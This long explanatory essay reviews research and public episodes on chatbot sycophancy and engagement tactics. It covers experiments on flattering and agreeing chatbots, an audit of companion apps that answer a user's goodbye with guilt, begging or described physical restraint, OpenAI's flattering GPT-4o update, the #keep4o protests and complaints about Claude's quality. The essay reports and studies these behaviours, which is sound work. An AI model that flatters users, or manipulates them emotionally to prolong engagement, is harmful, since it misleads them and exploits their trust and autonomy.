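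Someone who complains that OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter them to keep them hooked is claiming both that OpenAI's choices caused the flattery and that OpenAI was trying to keep them hooked. If the flattery is a side effect of training, only the second claim is wrong. An accusation that OpenAI planned ChatGPT's goblins would be wrong in the same way.

Praise alone cannot settle whether a company intended it. Suppose the user in the example now considers three possibilities. They think there is a 60% chance that the assistant is impartial and praises people in 30% of its replies. They also see a 20% chance that training gave it a habit of praise by accident, and a 20% chance that the company wanted the praise to increase engagement. In either of those cases it would praise them in 90% of its replies. After one compliment, each of the three explanations has a probability of one third:

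0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

After many more compliments, the user could be nearly certain that the assistant habitually praises people, but accident and intention would still be equally likely explanations. To tell them apart, the user would need other evidence, such as internal documents or a pattern that follows the company's interests. If closing offers became more frequent whenever users tried to leave, for instance, an accident would be harder to believe. Even then, a reward for longer conversations could have produced the pattern without anyone planning the offers, though a company that chose such a reward should have foreseen that possibility.

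The distinction between accidental and designed habits affects what users can expect. A company has little reason to keep an accidental habit that annoys people, so complaints may be enough to get rid of it, but it has more reason to keep a habit that makes money. Only the company can change the training in either case, so it makes sense to hold it responsible even for accidental habits.

Blaming the model can be a useful shorthand. A user who concludes that a certain model invents references will check the next list it produces. But the company collects the subscription fee, and a user who feels betrayed by the model may overlook the company's part in the design.

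Users who blame themselves are partly right, since a leading question can make a sycophantic answer more likely. But the Reddit user who blamed people for giving ChatGPT contradictory ideas blamed them too much, because the model could have pointed out the contradiction. Some users could probably have done little more, such as the one who told GPT-5 to stop ending its replies with offers.

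## What recognition does to trust and to use

Someone who decides that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter them may stop believing its compliments and still trust its recipes. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed a widely used way of dividing trust into parts in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. Writing about organizations, they defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. People decide whether to take that risk partly by judging the other party's ability (competence in a particular area), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person trusting them) and integrity (sticking to principles that person finds acceptable).

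The three parts help predict how a discovery about a chatbot's design will affect users' trust, even if the chatbot has no goodwill or principles of its own.

### Which part each discovery should damage

An invented reference should reduce trust in a chatbot's ability, at least with references, but it need not affect trust in its benevolence, because people forgive honest mistakes. A shopper who finds out that a chatbot was secretly promoting sponsored books should lose trust in both its benevolence and its integrity, even if it knows a great deal about novels, because it put a sponsor's interests first and hid this. Someone who realizes that Meta's chatbot could not guarantee the secrecy it promised should doubt its integrity, however good its answers are.

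The effect of flattery is harder to predict. A user who recognizes it may still find it kind, and so could still trust the chatbot's benevolence. Trust in its integrity should fall because the praise was insincere, and so should trust in its ability to judge the user's work.

A user who doesn't recognize the flattery should find the chatbot more perceptive, because it reached the user's own conclusion, and also kinder and fairer. Whether flattery raises or lowers trust should therefore depend on whether the user recognizes it. Three teams have run relevant experiments, and their results seem to conflict.

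### Agreement with and without praise

Sycophantic chatbots tend to praise users and adopt their opinions. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated these two behaviours in a study where 224 American adults discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose this topic because opinion in a preliminary survey was fairly evenly split, with 45% in favour and 40% against.

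The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two of its four versions then argued only for that opinion, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One version of each kind praised the participant, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other kept to a dry, professional tone. Afterwards, participants rated whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. Sun and Wang turned these ratings into an authenticity score, with 7 the most authentic.

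| | Praised the participant | Dry tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the participant's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept presenting both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adopting people's opinions made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them, but more authentic when its tone was dry. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but suspect a strategy when they see several at once.

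The evidence for this is modest. Judging by the standard errors, neither the gap of 0.48 in the first column nor the gap of 0.38 in the second is statistically significant, though the contrast between them is (p = 0.033). Participants also rated the praising chatbots as barely more complimentary than the dry ones (4.97 against 4.81), so it is hard to be sure that the praise caused the difference.

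The effect on trust is even less direct. Sun and Wang do not report average trust for the four versions of the chatbot. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on trust passed through perceived authenticity. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. Through its effect on perceived authenticity, adopting the user's opinion lowered trust when the chatbot praised people and raised it when its tone was dry.

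But praise also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with higher trust. Agreement made them less irritated and defensive, which was associated with more confidence in the chatbot's competence. The flattering chatbot that agreed with everything therefore lost trust by seeming fake and gained some by being pleasant, and the analysis does not establish which effect was larger.

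Participants' comments illustrate the difference. Of the people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 were sceptical, and one compared it to a "yes man". A 26-year-old whose chatbot had agreed in a dry tone also noticed the agreement, but did not think the bot was programmed to agree. He said, "I think I was making good points". Sun and Wang had instructed the chatbot to support whatever he believed, and its dry tone may have helped to mislead him.

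The dry, agreeing chatbot may also have entrenched opinions the most. Among its users who began with a clear view, 72.9% held it at least as strongly afterwards, compared with 57.1% of those whose dry chatbot presented both sides. Sun and Wang treat this as exploratory, since attitudes changed little overall.

### Agreement that was plainly false

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a 2024 version of ChatGPT. Unlike opinions about self-driving cars, its questions had correct answers that people could look up, such as the month in which Napoleon died.

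Each of 100 participants answered three questions. For each one, they wrote an answer, could check it with a chatbot, and then gave a second answer. Half had standard ChatGPT, and half had a version that Carro had instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along.

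Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Trust, measured by a questionnaire before and after the task, rose in the first group and fell in the second, though by less than one point on a five-point scale.

The figure of 29 probably overstates how many people trusted the agreeing chatbot. Carro counted participants as trusting it if they consulted it and gave the answer it supported. But it supported the answer they had already written down, so anyone who consulted it and kept their own answer counted as trusting it. Among the participants who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the chatbot throughout, and 15 of them described its responses as unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them.

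Carro concludes that people distrusted the chatbot's agreement itself, whether or not they could confirm that it was wrong. The comments support this, but the questionnaire supports it only weakly. Trust fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers, but the chatbot's mistakes would have lowered their trust in its ability whatever the cause of those mistakes. Among those who did not see the answers, the change could have been due to chance, but that subgroup had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real fall.

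Carro's participants also had unusually good reasons to be suspicious. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, and many participants attributed it to the customized version or to the prompt they had to enter, which drew the model's attention to their beliefs. Carro also excluded 70 other people, 41% of the total, because they had not followed the instructions or because the agreeing chatbot had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. This left the conversations in which the sycophancy was most consistent.

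The damage seems to have been limited to this chatbot. Most people in the agreeing group said they would keep using language models, and 38% specified different conditions, such as using the standard ChatGPT.

### Agreement that nobody could check

Agreement had the opposite effect in the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. The endorsing version endorsed participants' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

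People who received endorsement from the chatbot reported 8% more performance trust and 9% more moral trust than people who received disapproval. Performance trust covers whether a system is capable and dependable, so it corresponds roughly to ability. Moral trust covers whether it is truthful and considerate, so it combines integrity with benevolence. The endorsed group also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

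Every aspect of trust that the experiment measured rose, even though the advice made people more one-sided. People whose chatbot endorsed them felt 25% more strongly that they had been right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that such words were about as common among people whose chatbot had disapproved of them. The researchers had fixed the verdict in advance for both groups, so neither received an impartial judgement, and participants evidently could not tell from the conversation whether they had.

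The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies for approval. The differences therefore combine any trust people gained from being endorsed with any they lost when told they had behaved badly. Some of the people who were criticised may simply have resented a chatbot that took the other person's side for eight rounds.

### Could people tell that the agreement was unearned?

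The three experiments are consistent if the outcome depends on whether people could see that the chatbot would have agreed with them regardless. Carro's participants asked for a fact and saw the chatbot endorse their guess. Sun and Wang's chatbot began with a balanced view and then abandoned it, and the compliments made it easier to guess why. Cheng and colleagues' participants had much less evidence. Their chatbot had no earlier position to abandon, it was given only one side of the story, and participants couldn't look up who had behaved badly.

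A detail from another experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. The 804 participants read prepared replies to a conflict, some in a machine-like style and some in the warm style of a close friend. Endorsement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the style was machine-like. The published coefficients, read in the usual way, imply almost no gain when it was warm. This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that a dry tone makes agreement more believable. But the difference between the styles was only just significant, and there was no such difference for performance trust.

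The explanation remains an inference, because none of the three teams randomly assigned some people to recognize the sycophancy and others to miss it. The comparison chatbots also differed. Carro used a standard chatbot that was free to correct people, Sun and Wang used a balanced one, and Cheng and colleagues used one that disapproved of the user. An agreeable chatbot could look bad beside the standard one and good beside the disapproving one even if nobody recognized the sycophancy.

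An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same agreeable conversation about a dispute, then showing only one group the chatbot agreeing just as readily with the other person in the dispute. If recognition itself lowers trust, that group should trust the chatbot less. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest in their preprint that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere.

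### Companion apps that argue with a goodbye

Flattery can feel like help, but it is harder to see what users gain when a chatbot tries to stop them from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which looked at apps that offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of chat logs, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave while there is still time to respond.

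To audit six popular apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with a companion. They then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there (an earlier version of the paper gave 43%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

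The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without pressing them to stay. Flourish focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

The audit does not show whether the other five companies planned the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a jealous lover who objects to a goodbye may be playing the part that users chose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training or the developers' prompts, or were an unplanned side effect.

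### What the manipulative replies did

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a farewell, and each received one of six randomly chosen replies. They could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a single exchange of this kind from a fictional company's app. They rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from the two experiments.

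| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
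| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline is that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, which comes from the promise of "one more thing":

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The ratio is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, this reply gained about three messages and 82 seconds. A curious user also has to write back to find out what the "one more thing" is.

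Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment right after the reply, and the researchers used mediation analysis to test which of these explained the extra use. Curiosity explained it for the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the additional messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the additional time, which suggests that angry users wrote back briefly and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra use. Guilt may matter more to people who have known a companion for months than to people who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier.

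The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the "one more thing" reply again. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Among those who had talked for fifteen minutes, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Polite replies were more common, even after the chatbot had described grabbing the user's arm. One person who received that reply offered to come back later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The researchers had expected such courtesy towards machines because of Nass and Moon's experiments, and here it kept people in conversations they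 were trying to end.

### When use rises and trust falls

A company that counted only messages would consider all five manipulative replies a success, because it would count angry messages the same as friendly ones. But begging and grabbing reduced trust even as they increased use, and made people much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it.

This comparison is limited because the people who kept chatting and the people who rated the app were different groups. The second group also judged only one line from an unfamiliar product, and saying you would leave an app is much easier than leaving it. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure ability, benevolence and integrity separately either. But perceived manipulation, which is a judgement about motives, was the strongest link between a reply and the intention to leave. After the first experiment, participants on Reddit described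 the chatbot as "clingy" and "possessive", complaints about how it treated them rather than about its competence.

Longer conversations could still mean less use overall. Suppose every conversation lasts 15 minutes plus any time after the farewell, and the user has a 5% chance of giving up the app for good after each one. The user will then have 1/0.05 = 20 conversations on average. Begging the user to stay lengthens each conversation from 916 to 942 seconds, or by 2.8%. If it also raises the chance of quitting from 5% to anything above 5.14%, the company loses more time than it gains. The 5% is invented, but at any starting rate, a relative increase in quitting of more than 2.8% would outweigh the added time. A test that ended with the conversation would not detect the extra quitting.

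The promise of "one more thing" works better for the company, because it kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to leave. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. However, participants in the last experiment rated this reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Some may have recognized the tactic and not minded it. Others might have minded if the "one more thing" had turned out to be trivial, but they read only the promise.

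A later summary by De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. If so, recognition can reduce or increase short-term use. A user who recognizes a teasing promise as manipulation may lose interest and leave, while one who recognizes coercion may stay to argue.

The sycophancy experiments also showed that people can use a chatbot without trusting it. The 15 people who followed Carro's agreeing chatbot despite calling it unreliable lost little, since it only repeated their own answers. Cheng and colleagues found a more worrying case in an experiment where 801 people read the same replies, but some were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who thought the replies came from an AI trusted them less and rated them lower. Yet a sycophantic reply changed their view of the conflict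 as much as it changed the other group's. Someone can therefore be sceptical of a chatbot in general and still adopt its opinion of a particular conflict.

Users who lose trust in a system are not necessarily better protected, and they may keep using it even if they are unhappy with it. To find out whether people trust a design, companies would have to ask them, then check months later whether they were still using it.

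### Users who recognize a design and like it

Some users know that a behaviour is designed and want it anyway, like Shi and colleagues' participants who recognized flattery and still preferred it. They have a reasonable case, since people enjoy novels and films designed to move them, and knowing this doesn't make the enjoyment a mistake. Karpas gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew the creature was not alive, but many cared for it devotedly.

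Designed warmth can also come with honest advice. When Sun and Wang's chatbot praised people but kept presenting both sides, many participants liked the combination. One appreciated that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness. A lonely person who understands how the app works may reasonably decide that the comfort is worth having.

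The main objection is that such users may be dependent on the product, so their choice to continue is weak evidence that it is good for them. People who rely on a companion have a motive to excuse its behaviour, and those with few friends may accept treatment they would otherwise refuse. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas has proposed attachment, the psychology of close emotional bonds, as the right framework for understanding AI companions. He told Karpas that we keep going back to a good friend, but some of us also keep going back to a needy or abusive partner. Neither the number of visits nor the grief that some users felt when Replika and GPT-4o changed would distinguish the two kinds of relationship, since people return to both and grieve for both.

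These experiments cannot show whether users become dependent. Cheng and colleagues claim in their title that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but after a single exchange their participants only stated how likely they were to return. People can intend to return to a service, such as a good dentist, without being dependent on it. De Freitas and colleagues studied strangers in conversations of 15 minutes or less, which is too short for anyone to become dependent. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow users for months and find out whether they tried to cut down, whether stopping distressed them and whether the app was replacing their friends.

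Without such evidence, it is fairer to judge a preference by the particular behaviour than by the whole product. If a user recognizes a warm tone as designed and says they like it, there is little reason to overrule them, especially if they could switch it off and keep the rest of the product. A companion that begs people to stay is harder to defend, because it does so just after they have said they want to leave. Some users may sincerely enjoy that too, as part of a romance they are acting out. An app could ask them in advance, when they are not trying to leave.

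## Episodes in which many users noticed a change

A company can change its product for everyone at once, so users can lose overnight a designed behaviour they like. Many people then notice the change in the same week and compare their guesses about it in public. The company usually has to respond, and we can check the guesses against its response. This check is imperfect because companies have reasons to describe their mistakes favourably.

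### Replika removes erotic role-play

In February 2023, an update abruptly stopped Replika's artificial partners from taking part in erotic role-play. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article on research by De Freitas and colleagues, Boles (2026) explains that Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors. The update also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some experienced it as a romantic rejection.

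Startup Daily reported at the time that Luka, the company behind Replika, had not yet responded to the Italian ruling or to claims that the features were gone. Users had to rely on a Reddit post, apparently by the Replika team, which indicated that the features would not return. A moderator posted links to sources of support, including Reddit's suicide watch. The removal turned out to be temporary, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots.

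Users correctly noticed that Replika had changed. Some felt that their companion had rejected them, but Luka had changed the software for everyone. Knowing this may not have helped them much, since they had still lost the partner they were used to.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts made on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. On the Replika forum, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. On the ChatGPT forum, it rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. People on both forums wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

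De Freitas told Boles that these are word counts, not clinical assessments. Part of the increase may also reflect who was posting, because upset users have more reason to visit a forum than contented ones. In a survey from the same research, which avoids some of these problems, users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

There is less evidence on trust. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues that found reduced trust as well as grief when AI companions changed their behaviour. On the Replika forum, negative posts remained more common for close to a month. This shows how long people stayed upset in public, but not how much they trusted Luka, since they could have calmed down and still trusted it less, or kept their subscriptions while still angry.

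Changes like the one at Replika have since become common. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 that altered or ended people's relationships with an AI. Users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling on the platforms' Reddit forums immediately after these changes. The reaction was generally stronger when a change took away more of what had sustained the relationship.

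Apart from changes that cut off access to the companion entirely, Do and colleagues included only changes that users had reacted badly to, so we can't use their results to estimate how often an update causes distress. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before their conversation with an AI ended, whereas Replika's users had no warning.

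### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that it had supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

This time the users were right. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin", but quoted its admission that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

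OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, and one of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that, in combination, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone wanting flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs are worth 5 points to the candid answer and 9 to the flattering one. If the thumbs count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins:

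- candid: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4
- flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If the thumbs count for 40% of the score, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will make flattery more common. The flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs count for more than a third, even if nobody changes their opinion of either answer.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, these user trials measured engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while the company's expert testers sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI released the update anyway. The user trials were badly suited to finding the fault because they relied partly on user approval, which had caused it.

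Users liked the model in the trials but complained about it a few days later. The two groups may have been different people, and a habit of praise is easier to spot after many replies or when other people share the replies they received.

Some users suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. The company's account contradicts this, and the withdrawal within days fits an accident better than a plan. Still, OpenAI chose to train on users' approval and had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the release.

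Users probably remained suspicious after OpenAI rolled back the update. The Reddit users who tested ChatGPT with deliberately flawed business plans were writing between July and December 2025, months after the rollback. Without similar posts from before April, we can't tell whether the episode made people more suspicious or whether they would have noticed the praise anyway.

### GPT-4o disappears and returns

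On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. The change was obvious to users, who argued under the hashtag #keep4o about whether GPT-5 was an adequate replacement. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It later acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to adapt.

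*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and looked for ten kinds of complaint or attachment. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work. These figures include the 6% that did both. One creative professional called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business".

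Together, these two kinds of attachment appeared in about a third of the posts, and 59% fitted none of the ten categories. Most posts in the sample did not express grief, although news coverage concentrated on it.

Lai argues that removing users' choice turned private disappointment into a protest about their rights. Many posts did make this complaint, such as one that said "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". A computer also searched each post for phrases about losing a choice and for phrases about rights, consent and choice, then tested whether the two occurred together. The lists shared no phrases, but this statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because someone who complains that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. Lai presents the result as an association, not as proof of cause.

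The protest also shows why it is useful to separate trust in a model from trust in the company. People who had lost faith in OpenAI were asking it to return a model they still trusted, and one offered to forgive the company if it kept GPT-4o forever. Only OpenAI could run GPT-4o for them, so they still had to rely on the company.

### Switching models in emotional conversations

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it could still get replies from another model. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Users who had chosen GPT-4o later complained that a different model seemed to be replying. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might "switch mid-chat" to GPT-5 or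 a reasoning model if someone raised a sensitive or emotional subject.

The complaint was therefore well founded. A user who noticed a sudden change of tone while writing about a bereavement, and concluded that GPT-4o was no longer answering, could have been right. OpenAI had disclosed the practice 25 days earlier, but an announcement on a company's website is easy to miss, and the user had picked a model by name and could reasonably expect to get it.

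OpenAI had a good reason to switch models if the reasoning model was better at helping people in distress. But the switch happened in the conversations where a change of tone was most likely to hurt. It also made any later oddity harder to interpret, because a cool reply could come from GPT-4o itself or from another model. Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active, but they had to suspect a switch first. We can't tell from these announcements how many people lost trust as a result.

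### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and the protests resumed. The model had been available for 641 days and had been the default for 451 of them.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts in several languages that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them with GPT-4o mini. Unlike Lai's nine-day sample, these posts cover both removals of GPT-4o and the months between. People wrote about their experiences with GPT-4o, changes in its behaviour while it was still available, and how OpenAI was managing it. They wanted to keep it because of what they had built up through long use, and because they thought its replacements were inadequate and OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable.

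OpenAI's conduct became part of the dispute. At the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon". To users who had confided in the model, this was evidence of how the company regarded them, whatever the technical merits of the decision.

Both collections of posts are good evidence of why the protesters objected, but neither can show what most ChatGPT users thought. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. Wu's collection is much larger, but someone who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the difference, had little reason to post under a hashtag that demanded GPT-4o's return. People also write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

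### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Users often complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested whether they were less empathetic. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, eight about mental health and six of the kind people have with an AI companion. The fictional users included a lonely pensioner who was growing dependent on the chatbot and a 17-year-old who was self-harming. In each conversation, the user sent the same ten messages whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every conversation five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. Another AI system then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, three of which matter most here.

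| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly. GPT-5-mini was significantly better at recognizing danger, but also significantly more likely to give advice that a professional should give. The improvement was clearest in the self-harm conversation, where GPT-4o's average for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

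Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a real change but given it the wrong name. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because it differs too much from what the protesters used.

They tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, with their own short system prompt. If the coldness came from ChatGPT's system prompt, this test would have missed it. Klem and Peters found that a company's app and its developer interface can differ considerably in sycophancy.

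The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025. According to Wu, the latest fixed version OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, and OpenAI has never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Keeman and Keeman do not specify which version they tested, so they may not have tested the one people were mourning.

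The replacements are an even poorer match. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. Keeman and Keeman chose it as the least a free user would get, but many of the protesters were paying customers who had lost GPT-4o and got the full GPT-5. The other model, o4-mini, was built for reasoning and was never ChatGPT's general replacement for GPT-4o. A fair test of the complaint would compare the old and new default models inside ChatGPT.

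The AI judge defined empathy as attunement to the user's emotions, validation and reflecting feelings back, but people who called GPT-5 cold may have missed something else, such as its predecessor's jokes or enthusiasm. All three models scored close to 9, which left little room to distinguish a good reply from a moving one. Keeman and Keeman had no human experts score the replies, and they acknowledge earlier findings that apologetic wording can sway AI judges.

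The judge was EmpathyC, a commercial platform that Keido Labs develops and operates. Michael Keeman, the first author, founded Keido Labs, and both authors are affiliated with it. The paper discloses this and states that no AI provider funded the work. But its argument that developers need to measure several kinds of psychological safety is also an argument for a product like EmpathyC, and nobody had yet independently validated EmpathyC's scores. The commercial interest and the lack of validation don't make the scores wrong, but they are reasons to want a replication.

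Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o might have seemed more empathetic without scoring higher because its results varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people tend to remember the best moments of an experience. A few unusually perceptive replies could therefore have shaped their opinion of the whole model. For empathy, however, the standard deviations were close, at 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini. Typical scores were also around 9 on a scale that stops at 10, so wider variation is more likely to come from occasional bad conversations than from brilliant ones.

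At least part of the complaint has a simpler explanation. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", and Boles writes that the update reportedly made the model colder and less sycophantic. If so, the protesters were right that the model had lost some warmth, but some of what they had taken for understanding may have been flattery.

### Complaints that Claude had been weakened

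The disputes about GPT-4o concerned its personality, but in August and September 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude complained that the model had become less capable, especially at programming. Some concluded that Anthropic was secretly weakening it to save computing power when demand was high.

In September 2025 Anthropic confirmed the decline in a technical account and attributed it to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, another could insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted the step that selects the next piece of text. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

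Each bug affected a different set of requests, so a user whose code was ruined and a user who noticed nothing could both have been reporting accurately. Anthropic's evaluations had not captured the problems users reported, and the company admitted that it had struggled at first to distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints.

A second account, in April 2026, followed complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This time a deliberate decision was partly to blame. Anthropic had reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, which it said was because users were waiting too long for answers. It later reversed the change. A bug that made the tool lose track of its earlier reasoning and an instruction to write more concisely had also made the tool worse. Users who believed that Anthropic had chosen to make Claude Code think less were right, but that choice explained only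 part of what they had noticed.

Outsiders can't fully verify either account, because the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it saved money at its customers' expense. The details make the bugs believable, but they don't rule out other causes.

Users can therefore notice a real change in a system but misjudge what changed or why. They see only the replies, and a server fault, a new reward signal or a decision to cut costs can make replies worse in similar ways. Their complaints are still worth investigating, since they exposed faults that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests had missed. It is much harder to judge how much weight a new wave of complaints deserves, because that depends on how often users complain of a decline when nothing has changed, and companies rarely publish explanations of these false alarms.

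## Whether labels and warnings protect users

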